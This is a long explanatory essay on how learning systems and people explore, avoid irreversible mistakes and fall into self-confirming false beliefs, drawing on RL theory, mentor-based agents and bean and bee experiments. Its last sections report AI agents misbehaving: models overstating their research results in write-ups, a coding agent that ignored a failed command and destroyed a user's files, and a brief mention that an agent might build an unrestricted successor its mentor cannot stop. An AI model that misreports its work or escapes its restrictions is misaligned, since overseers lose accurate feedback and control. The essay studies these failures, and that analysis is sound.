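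Huttegger's reply seems the most useful for a system that acts, which has to decide on finite evidence. But it doesn't answer Dawid. The temperature forecaster whose medians were too low 80 times in 100 was overconfident over a finite period of a few months.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The checks described so far compare predictions with results. A system may need a warning before the result arrives, when its input is unlike anything it learned from. Detectors for this purpose score how unusual each input is and raise an alarm if the score is high enough.

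Such a detector can guarantee a limit on false alarms. Suppose it has the scores of 999 familiar inputs that it did not learn from, and raises an alarm if a new input's score is among the 50 highest of the 1,000. If the new input comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, however poor the scores are.

A similar guarantee holds when the system monitors continuously. The system keeps a running product that starts at 1 and multiplies it at each step by a number that would average 1 if nothing had changed. If nothing has changed, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

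In general, a detector can't be guaranteed to flag unfamiliar inputs. If it raises no alarm on 95% of familiar inputs, it must also raise none on a large range of possible inputs, and an unfamiliar source might produce only inputs in that range. Developers can measure how often a detector misses the unfamiliar examples they test it on, but it may miss others much more often.

In 2025 Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued that many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure the wrong thing, because they rely on the uncertainty or internal features of a classifier trained only on familiar classes. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label a picture of an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data do not remove this problem.

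A detector that caught every unfamiliar input would still not show that a model was right about familiar ones. The faulty thermostat's reading of 20 is the most ordinary input it receives. On the morning of day 100, the chicken saw nothing new until it was within the man's reach.

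## Whether a system can afford the tests, and when it needs outside help

The overconfident artist could find his error by working harder for a while, and he would lose little by trying. Some tests risk much greater losses. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent has no information about which is which. If it takes the first action with probability *q*, its chance of ending up in Hell is *q* when the first action is the bad one and 1 − *q* when the second is. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so no way of choosing guarantees better than even odds of avoiding Hell.

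An agent that explores too little keeps its errors, as the delivery robot did with route B, but exploring enough to remove them all includes trying the actions that can destroy it.

### Learning to act optimally

The theory of ideal agents has a standard for having explored enough. Let V*(h) be the most an agent could expect to earn from now on, given its history *h*, and let V(h) be what it will earn on average if it continues as it is. Both are weighted averages of future rewards between 0 and 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment it considers possible,

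V*(h) − V(h) → 0

as its history grows. The strong version requires this with probability one. The weak version requires only that the average gap over the agent's life go to zero, which permits bad mistakes if they become rare enough.

Both values are measured from the agent's current situation. Aslanides (2016) points out in *AIXIJS* that every policy is therefore optimal once the agent has fallen into a trap, because no other policy would do better from there. Russell's chicken, for example, meets the standard from day 101 onwards, once it is dead.

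AIXI does not meet the weak standard, because it may stop exploring, but several agents that add exploration to Bayesian reasoning do. Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, acts on it for one "effective horizon", and then picks again. The effective horizon is the stretch of future that holds nearly all the value the agent cares about. If each reward counts for 99% as much as the one before, the next 459 steps hold 99% of the value. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved that the expected gap between Thompson sampling's value and the best possible value goes to zero. They left open whether it meets the weak standard, though later papers report that it does. Thompson sampling tries only behaviour that is best under some hypothesis, so it may never learn what other actions do.

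Tor Lattimore proposed BayesExp in 2013. The agent explores to gain information, which it measures by how far it expects its posterior to move. If two hypotheses are equally probable, an experiment that is sure to show which is true yields one bit, and one for which they make the same predictions yields nothing. BayesExp calculates how much it could learn by exploring over its effective horizon. In Leike's version, if this exceeds a threshold that gradually falls to zero, the agent explores for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best and then checks again.

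Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which meets the strong standard if it does not become ever more far-sighted. Inq considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length. At each step, the probability that it takes the action required by the most informative *m*-step expedition starting *k* steps ago is

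min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information }

where η is a constant. Inq decides afresh at every step whether to continue. For a three-step expedition, each decision has a probability of at most 1/36, so Inq chooses to follow all three steps at most once in 46,656 attempts. If it committed itself to long expeditions, its expected reward would keep collapsing.

Exploration fades in BayesExp and Inq because they have only a finite amount to learn. An agent that starts with 1,024 equally probable hypotheses has ten bits of uncertainty, and on average it can't gain more than that. Exploring at random on a fixed schedule doesn't work as well, because an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step *t* may never learn about something that appears at ever longer intervals.

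### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that if an agent explores enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability one every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. This includes the agent's own destruction, however one defines "destruction". They assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1, the value of maximal reward forever. The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often.

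The proof first shows that the agent tries every plan infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent keeps returning to a button but presses it only *n* times in its whole life. A second environment could be identical to the real one until press *n* + 1, and then give maximal reward forever. A program can compute this environment, so the agent must learn to act optimally there too. But the agent never makes the last press, so it has the same experiences in both environments. In the second, it is repeatedly one press away from a value of 1, while its actual value stays clearly below 1. This contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal, so it must press the button infinitely often. The same argument extends to longer plans one step at a time, because an agent that keeps carrying out all but the last step is repeatedly one step away from finishing.

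If each attempt at a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1%, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

One of the three authors recalls suspecting as a child that he might be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, but he thought flight unlikely and never tried. It still bothered him that he might be missing something enormous and could never find out.

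An event is "accessible", in the technical sense used here, if some situation that a program could recognise keeps recurring, and a plan of fixed length that starts there would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. Otherwise it is inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its destruction has become inaccessible. They note that mental hospitals keep pens away from some patients because almost any ordinary ability includes the ability to harm oneself. "Incapacitated" suits a person or an advanced robot better than a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself.

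The definition also covers a milder case, in which an agent keeps trying a dangerous plan but gets better at surviving it. If the chance of death is 1/4 the first time, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it eventually falls below any fixed ε. Death then counts as inaccessible, provided the agent has no plan more dangerous than this one. The agent has a one-half chance of surviving every attempt, and it loses no abilities. The theorem therefore allows a third outcome besides death and helplessness, but only for agents whose worst options keep getting safer.

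For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem covers only events that are accessible in situations making up a lasting share of the agent's time. According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even if the environment contains a heaven.

### Why theorists assume that mistakes can be undone

Leike and colleagues had already warned that such an agent "has to explore all the traps because they might contain hidden treasure". Regret is a stricter standard. It measures the reward an agent loses from the start compared with the best policy, so it penalises falling into traps. But in Heaven or Hell, an agent that chooses wrongly loses reward at every later step, so its regret grows in proportion to time, and no algorithm is guaranteed to avoid this.

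To prove that regret grows more slowly, theorists therefore usually assume that mistakes can be undone. For Thompson sampling, Leike and colleagues assume recoverability, which means that an agent that has behaved as badly as possible until a late date can switch to the best policy and lose almost nothing. Whether this holds depends partly on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose an agent needs ten steps without reward to recover from a mistake, and then earns the maximum reward at every step. If it weights each step's reward at 90% of the previous step's, it keeps only 35% of the value it could have had without the mistake. At 99.9%, it keeps 99%.

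Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption that every mistake is reversible with another simplifying assumption, that noise follows a normal distribution. Algorithms that assume normal noise usually do only slightly worse when the noise is different, but those that assume reversibility can fail catastrophically when a mistake is irreversible, because the assumption rules out catastrophe.

### How much the theorem implies in practice

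The theorem concerns infinite time, so it can't be used to predict when the agent will be destroyed. Consider an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step *t*, where each exploration has a 1% chance of killing it. The agent is certain to die eventually, but it has an 87% chance of surviving the first million steps and a 75% chance of surviving the first trillion. Its chance of survival falls below one half only after about 10³⁰ steps. The danger in practice depends on how much of the exploration comes early. Agents that explore to gain information do much of their exploring early, because that is when they have the most to learn.

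The theorem also assumes that the agent rules out no computable environment. The proof depends on environments that turn into heaven after one more press of a button. An agent that gave these no probability could leave the button alone, and few people would consider that agent unreasonable. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against demanding optimality in every computable environment, but it does not show that an agent with more modest aims must risk its life.

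An agent with modest aims still has to know which tests to skip, and it can get this from prior knowledge. Plaut and colleagues describe methods that give the agent a list of catastrophic actions, or one policy that is certainly safe. These methods work if the information is correct. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested agents on slot machines where the high-reward lever could contain a trap. Bayesian agents that began with the false belief that the world was mostly safe kept pulling the dangerous lever and had high rates of catastrophe. Agents that made no assumption about whether the world was safe avoided much of this harm, but got substantially less reward than the Bayesian agents when the world was relatively safe.

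A second way is to take only actions that the agent can probably reverse. But the agent's model of what it can reverse may itself be wrong. This restriction also excludes much useful work. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleting records, submitting forms, sending messages and making financial transactions among the actions that AI agents can't easily undo. An early mistake of this kind can also limit which corrections are possible later, and each further step may build on an assumption that the agent never checked.

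Developers can also let a system make its mistakes in a simulator, where it learns about the dangers the simulator contains. Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball-dodging agent learned to exploit errors in its simulated game and lost most of its skill in the real one. Plaut and colleagues write that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations its training did not include. Cohen and colleagues compare this kind of training to childhood, when parents try to make sure that a child can break an arm but not her neck. By the time she leaves home, she should be able to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

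### Letting someone else explore

People who favour outside help accept the dilemma but deny that a system must learn everything by trying it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* points out that an agent in the real world can also ask for help. For example, a surgeon could supervise a surgical robot and take over in difficult cases. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a post about the destruction theorem, Cohen advises against having an agent explore at all and recommends leaving exploration to "a person or some trusted entity".

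The helper could watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. This interferes least with an agent that is otherwise doing well, but the helper must recognise every danger in time. Cohen and colleagues prefer a mentor who chooses actions, because some disastrous sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that even a person who would not recognise the danger may never carry them out.

Their agent, Mentee, has a prior over environments and another over policies the mentor might be following. When it explores, the mentor picks the action. The probability that Mentee defers at a given step is the sum, over every length *m* and every *k* from 0 to *m* − 1, of

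1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{ 1, (η/m) × I(m, k) }

where I(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, *k* steps ago, from following the mentor for *m* steps. With η = 0.1, if one step with the mentor promises two bits, the term for *m* = 1 contributes ½ × 0.2, or 10%.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and that in the limit Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's. Mentee has only a finite amount to learn from the mentor, so its predictions about the mentor's policy become accurate. If the mentor's policy would then do better than its own, Mentee would predict this and change its behaviour. The proof assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that Mentee's horizon stays bounded.

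This guarantee does not ensure that Mentee avoids disaster. Mentee explores safely if its mentor is safe, but when it acts on its own it may still generalise badly and destroy itself. The guarantee holds even if Mentee falls into a trap, because it compares Mentee with a mentor starting from Mentee's current position, and the mentor would do no better from inside the trap.

In the experiments, agents moved around a grid of 100 squares. Some squares, at least five moves from the start, dispensed a reward of 1 on 75% of steps. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into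 traps. This shows that the danger also exists in finite time, but the grid was small and had many traps, and the mentor knew where all of them were.

### When the mentor is wrong too

A mentor who avoids something harmless limits what the agent can learn. Suppose Mentee joined the tribe that performs a ritual before dawn, with an elder as its mentor. The elder would never skip the ritual, so Mentee would never see a morning without it by deferring to him. Unless its own beliefs already favoured skipping, Mentee would keep performing the ritual and do exactly as well as its mentor.

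The problem is worse if the mentor does something harmful. A student of the New York physician who spread typhoid with his hands would have learned to examine patients the same way. Mentee's guarantee would still hold, because it compares Mentee only with the mentor.

A second opinion helps less when both parties make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent and its mentor each judge 5% of dangerous actions to be safe. If their errors are independent, both will miss 0.25% of dangerous actions. If they learned from the same textbook, they may miss the same 5%, and asking adds nothing. An agent may also fail to ask. Mentee calculates from its own beliefs how much it would learn from its mentor, so if it is almost certain of something false, it expects to learn almost nothing.

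The mentor doesn't have to be very good. In 2019 Vanessa Kosoy showed that, when there are finitely many states, an agent can learn to act optimally if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The agent can find out which of the mentor's actions work best, but it relies on the mentor to show it which ones are safe.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues close the gap in Mentee's guarantee. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place but acts separately, so an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has failed. When their agent asks for help in an unfamiliar situation, it records the situation and what the mentor did. In a new situation, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent takes that action if its record contains a similar enough situation in which the mentor did the same.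 Otherwise it asks for help and does what the mentor does.

This requires that what is safe in one situation be nearly as safe in similar ones. On an X-ray, for example, a spot of 3.1 mm probably carries about the same risk as one of 3 mm. If so, the agent's regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps *T*. Apart from constants and, for regret, a logarithm, each is at most

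T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring the constants, an agent in a one-dimensional world would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps, or 3%. With ten dimensions it would ask on 53% of steps. The agent also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

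*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes an agent cautious by giving it a prior that allows for a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large, even though its real rewards are between 0 and 1. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. If it assigns probability *p* to receiving −*L* forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value is −1 or lower, so with *L* = 999, a *p* of 0.2% is enough.

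Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if *L* is large enough, the agent will never cause a given event, such as a particular kind of catastrophe, before a mentor has caused it. Nobody has to tell the agent what the event is. The required *L* doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event.

Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. The share of steps they control approaches zero, but it may do so slowly. If each reward counts for 99% as much as the one before, the schedule in the proof would still leave mentors in control of about 70% of steps around step one million, and about 4% around step one trillion.

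The agent is an ideal that no computer can run exactly. It can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve anything its mentors couldn't. It might also build a successor without its restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The guarantee also requires that no mentor ever cause the bad event, and it weakens each time one does.

A mentor is not always available, and Plaut and colleagues would like to know how an agent could learn caution without one. They suggest it might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people become more careful about food after a serious case of food poisoning. Their model does not yet include this kind of learning.

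## What experiments show about people and AI agents

People learn caution from bad experiences, but they can learn too much of it. Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one. Someone who gets food poisoning at a good restaurant may likewise never go back.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. They proposed that people's and organisations' dislike of risk and change, which researchers often attribute to character or culture, could result from the way they learn. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, give the example of someone who tries a lecture series that is usually good, hears a boring talk and stops going. If the series were usually boring but the first talk was excellent, the same person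 would go back and soon find out that most of the talks were boring.

In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the argument from learners who give up a disappointing option to learners who only choose it less often. Suppose each talk in a series is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, so the average is 0. People who enjoy their first talk attend nine more, and the others attend only one more. The later talks average 0, so on average the first group rates its ten talks at 0.1 and the second group rates its two talks at −0.5. Everyone has judged each talk they attended correctly, but the average opinion across both groups is −0.2.

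These arguments are theoretical, and Rich and Gureckis note that the effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory with a single unpredictable option. Clearer evidence comes from games in which people encounter many objects and must learn which ones to approach.

### A game about beans

*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) describes a computer game in which 88 students had to survive by eating beans. Some beans added 10 units of energy and others removed 10. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles, and neither feature alone separated good beans from bad ones. Each of 36 beans appeared three times, and students learned a bean's effect only by eating it.

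Afterwards, the students correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones, where guessing would have given 50%. A student who mistook a good bean for a bad one would leave it alone and not discover the mistake. As the game went on, the students ate fewer bad beans but no more good beans than at the start.

Missing feedback explains the gap better than a general tendency to pay more attention to bad outcomes. Fazio and colleagues ran a version of the game with 208 other students and told some of them what each bean they rejected would have done. The gap disappeared for these students. It remained for those who learned only about the beans they accepted, whether the instructions described the game as winning points or as avoiding losses.

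Full feedback did not remove every bias. When the students saw beans that had not appeared in the game, they tended to call them bad, although as many of these beans resembled good ones as bad ones. Students with full feedback did this about as much as the others, so missing feedback can't fully explain their wariness.

### A false rule that always predicts correctly

Students in the bean game had to remember many separate cases. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) studied people who could get every answer right with one rule, and found that many settled on a false rule. They call such a stable false belief a learning trap.

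Li, Gureckis and Hayes describe and repeat the game in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (2021). Players are beekeepers who decide whether to harvest honey from cartoon bees that differ in four features, such as number of legs and body pattern. Harvesting from a friendly bee earns 1 point, and harvesting from a dangerous one loses 3. Only bees with a particular combination of two features are dangerous. Suppose the dangerous bees are those with two legs and a spotted body, but a player believes that all two-legged bees are dangerous.

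| Bee | Truth | What the player does | What the player observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six legs, striped | Friendly | Harvests | Gains 1, as predicted |
| Six legs, spotted | Friendly | Harvests | Gains 1, as predicted |
| Two legs, striped | Friendly | Avoids | Nothing |
| Two legs, spotted | Dangerous | Avoids | Nothing |

The player's belief is self-confirming. In a round of 16 bees, four of each kind, the player earns 8 points by acting on it, but would earn 12 by following the true rule. Bees of the same kind always give the same result, so bad luck doesn't explain why the player keeps the false belief.

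In the earlier version from 2015, 101 people each saw 64 bees. In a final test without feedback, people who had learned only from the bees they harvested chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those who had learned about every bee. Rich and Gureckis also simulated a learner that concentrates on whichever features seem useful. It fell into the trap when it learned only from the bees it harvested, but not when it got the same amount of feedback about randomly chosen bees. The cause was therefore that its own choices selected the evidence, not that it had too little evidence.

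According to Li and colleagues, fewer than 25% of people in the 2018 study learned the true rule when they got feedback only on the bees they harvested, while most people with full feedback did. FORRT's *The limits of learning*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful replication in 2021, but the size of the effect varies. In the final test, 39.1% of Li and colleagues' participants in the matching condition followed a one-feature rule. *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a game with three features instead of four, 21.3% followed a one-feature rule and 48% learned the true rule.

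### Which remedies worked

Liu and colleagues tested whether the first bees people meet affect who gets stuck on a one-feature rule. They divided 456 people into six groups. For some, the first 24 bees made a single feature seem enough to identify the dangerous ones. Others met every kind of friendly bee before the first dangerous one, which should have discouraged a one-feature rule. The table shows which rule people followed in the final test. Those not counted in it followed neither rule.

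| Feedback | First 24 bees | True rule | One-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every bee | Random order | 72% | 5.3% |
| On every bee | Encouraged the false rule | 72% | 8% |
| On every bee | Discouraged the false rule | 83.8% | 3.7% |
| Only on harvested bees | Random order | 48% | 21.3% |
| Only on harvested bees | Encouraged the false rule | 40% | 42.7% |
| Only on harvested bees | Discouraged the false rule | 54% | 28.9% |

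With full feedback, few people got stuck even after a misleading start. Without full feedback, a misleading start doubled the share of people who followed a one-feature rule, but a helpful start did not reliably reduce that share. Liu and colleagues tried the helpful start again with new pictures, and then with more dangerous bees early on. In the three attempts, the helpful start reduced the use of one-feature rules only once and never increased the use of the true rule.

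Li and colleagues had more success by reversing the payoffs. They tested 215 people, some of whom played a game where three quarters of the bees took away 1 point and the rest gave 3. Among people who learned only from the bees they harvested, the odds of using the true rule rather than a one-feature rule were about eight times as high in this version. Li and colleagues think that frequent losses made people pay closer attention. But the reversal also makes a one-feature rule overrate some bees. If only two-legged, spotted bees are worth harvesting, a player who harvests all two-legged bees will lose points on the striped ones, which exposes the error.

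In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) let trapped learners observe a partner who followed the best rule. This freed a significant number of them, but most stayed trapped. The main obstacle was inferring the partner's rule from the partner's choices. A mentor who always acts correctly may therefore not be enough, because the learner also has to understand what the mentor is doing.

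### Children who try things they expect to be bad

Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, adapted the bee game for young children. Players chose whether to put each of 16 blocks on a machine. Three of the four kinds of block earned a sticker, and the fourth took away two. Adults played online for stars worth money. In the first study, only 10% of 42 adults learned the true rule, while 69% followed a one-feature rule.

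A later study compared 64 children aged four to seven with 45 adults. For the first four blocks, each player also guessed whether the block was good or bad before seeing any result.

| | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of good blocks tried | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| Estimated chance of trying a block they expected to be bad | 76% | 29% | 6% |
| Average final stickers or stars, starting from 4 | 8.75 | 10.53 | 11.16 |

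The odds of learning the true rule rather than a one-feature rule were about ten times as high for the younger children as for adults, and about three times as high for the older children. Liquin and Gopnik found no evidence that children and adults differed in which blocks they expected to be bad, but the children were much more willing to try those blocks. Age made no further difference to learning once Liquin and Gopnik took into account how many blocks each player had tried. In another study, they gave children and adults the kind of evidence that the other group usually produces, and each group then learned like the other.

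The comparison was somewhat uneven because children played in person and could see the blocks they had already tried, sorted into good and bad, while adults watched videos online. The children's advantage did not clearly carry over to blocks of a new colour.

The youngest children learned the most but earned the least, so whether the adults made a mistake depends on how long they expected to use what they learned. Each kind of block appeared four times. A player who tried an unfamiliar kind on its first appearance would lose 2 if it was bad and earn 1 on each of four turns if it was good, so trying it was worthwhile only if the chance that it was good was above one third. In Li and colleagues' original version of the bee game, each combination of the two relevant features appeared 32 times during learning. Players gained 1 for approaching a friendly bee and lost 3 for approaching an unfriendly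 one, so an unfamiliar kind was worth trying if its chance of being friendly was above 3/35, or about 9%. Avoiding unfamiliar kinds may have been sensible for many adults in the block game, but in the bee game it made sense only if they were nearly certain the bees were unfriendly.

### Language models that explore too little

An AI agent can also keep a false belief because it never tries the action that would correct it. Even when it receives the evidence, it may not use it, or may report a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. These failures need different remedies.

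Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, examined three weaknesses in how language models choose in slot-machine problems and tic-tac-toe. The models were greedy, settling too early on whatever looked best. They had a frequency bias, favouring actions that had already appeared often. They also had a "knowing-doing gap", meaning they didn't always act on what they knew. For example, a model might work out that it should try another lever and then pull the familiar one anyway.

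Telling such a model why exploration is useful may not be enough, because the model may already be able to explain this itself. Schmied and colleagues trained models by trial and error on their own written reasoning, rewarding good results. This made the models explore more and narrowed the gap between what they could explain and what they did.

Those experiments date from April 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable. The results show that a model can know a great deal and still explore badly, but they don't show how greedy current models are. Success at long software tasks doesn't show that either, because a coding agent usually gets an error message when its code fails but gets no signal when an approach it rejected would have worked better.

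### Observations that agents receive and ignore

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, April 2026) studied agents that observe something correctly and then act as though they had not. In one example, an agent that needs a knife reads that there is one on the table in front of it, then reasons that it still needs to find a knife and goes to look elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases like this in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks in which agents read descriptions and type commands. For each case, they asked the model a yes-or-no question about the fact it had overlooked. They measured its belief from the scores it gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word:

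belief = (score of yes − score of no, given the history) − (score of yes − score of no, given no history)

The second part removes any general tendency to answer the question one way. Wang and colleagues reversed the sign when the true answer was "no", so a positive number always means a correct belief. To check the method, they compared its answers with what the agents wrote in their next step of reasoning. The two agreed in 96% of cases where the agent's reasoning implied "no" and 92% of those where it implied "yes".

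Before the agent acted, its belief was close to zero on average, meaning it had no strong opinion. After it acted, but before it saw the result, it held a strong, false belief. Seeing the result moved the belief only slightly towards the truth, and on average it stayed false. The agent seems to have treated its own action as evidence, much as the imitator in Ortega and colleagues' example became convinced that the prize was in the box it had picked.

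When Wang and colleagues cut the history to the last two turns, so that the crucial observation was easy to find, the agents still neglected it in 95% of the cases. Losing track of a long record therefore doesn't explain most of these failures. Wang and colleagues chose the cases because the agents had neglected an observation in them, so the 95% doesn't measure how often agents neglect what they observe. The neglect occurred both in agents trained to copy expert examples and in agents trained by trial and error, so trial-and-error training does not reliably prevent it.

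The remedy from Wang and colleagues makes the agent write down what it expected to happen, compare this with what happened, and write an updated description of the situation. Across three simulated environments, this raised success rates by an average of 6.8 percentage points on familiar tasks and 9.2 on unfamiliar ones. Small models that they had trained to use the method benefited most. When they only added instructions to DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model, the average gain was 3.3 points, and about 1.9 points where the model already reasoned before every action.

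The gain doesn't seem to come just from thinking longer. In one comparison on ALFWorld, DeepSeek succeeded 49.8% of the time with the method and 46.3% of the time when it was told to reflect several times, even though the repeated reflection used more words.

In Wang and colleagues' formulas and instructions, the agent already has the result when it writes down what it expected, although they describe this first step as a prediction made before the agent sees the result. This weakens the comparison, because the agent could adjust its stated expectation to match the result, and the comparison would then verify nothing. Zeng and colleagues' game-playing framework avoids this problem because a program fixes each prediction before the agent makes the move.

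### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025, a product manager lost files while trying out Gemini CLI, a Google tool that lets an AI model run commands on a computer. The following account is based on the user's reconstruction.

1. The user asked the agent to move the contents of a folder into a new folder.
2. The agent ran a command to create the new folder. The command failed, but the agent treated it as a success.
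3. The agent ran commands to move the files there. If a user tells Windows to move a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file.
4. Several files received the same name one after another, and each replaced the one before it.
5. The agent looked for the files, couldn't find them, and told the user that it had failed "completely and catastrophically".

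The files were already gone, so the overwriting is inferred from the commands and from how Windows handles them. Whether or not this inference is right, the agent should have listed the surrounding directory after trying to create the folder, to confirm that the folder was there. This check would have been quick and safe, unlike a beekeeper's test of whether a bee will sting. Copying the files, and deleting the originals only after checking the copies, would also have made a later mistake reversible.

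It is less clear whether the agent failed to observe that the folder was missing or failed to update after receiving an error message. If it never received a usable message, listing the directory would have solved the problem. If it received the message and misread it, it might have misread the directory listing too. A safeguard outside the model that refused to move any files until the folder existed would have worked in both cases.

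The agent's final report was frank but came too late to save the files, just as Russell's chicken learned the truth too late to act on it.

### Long tasks and overstated reports

A false belief about one delivery can ruin an agent's business in Vending-Bench, a test that Andon Labs introduced in February 2025. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. The best models at the time usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong.

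In one of these, the agent assumed that its order had arrived because the delivery date had come. It tried and failed to stock the machine with goods it did not have yet. It eventually decided to close the business, and when the simulation kept charging the daily fee, it tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Across models, the breakdowns did not cluster around when an agent's memory filled up. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that agents neglect observations even when their record is short.

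Andon Labs later released a harder version with delayed deliveries and suppliers who try to overcharge. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year with about $8,000 on average, again starting from $500. So agents can now cope with many setbacks over a long task. That score is ten months old, so it probably understates what current models can do. But we can't tell from the final balance how many false beliefs an agent held, or whether it corrected them or just made enough money to cover the losses they caused.

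An agent may also give people a false account of its work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, describes two models that tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but the models overstated their results in their write-ups.

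Epoch AI could recognise the overstatement because it had measured the gains itself. An inflated write-up doesn't show whether the model misread its experiments or described them as more successful than its own records supported. Better updating would help if it misread them, but not necessarily otherwise. Either way, a supervisor who reads only write-ups receives feedback that the agent has selected, and may approve another round of experiments on a method that does not work.

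### When agents recover

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their agents could act on a correct belief. In the same 100 cases, they added a description of the true situation to the agent's record. The agents' beliefs became correct and their success rates rose markedly. The agents could therefore plan the next step, but had been planning for the wrong situation. The test shows that agents can recover when someone who already knows the truth tells them, but not that they do so by themselves.

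The agents in Zeng and colleagues' framework had less help. When a prediction failed, the framework interrupted the plan, but the agent had to work out for itself what was wrong with its model of the game. Agents scored much higher with these interruptions than without them. This is better evidence of recovery, although it comes from games in which mistakes had minor consequences.

This kind of interruption happens only when a prediction fails. It would not help the beekeeper who avoids all two-legged bees, because every bee they harvest is friendly, as predicted.
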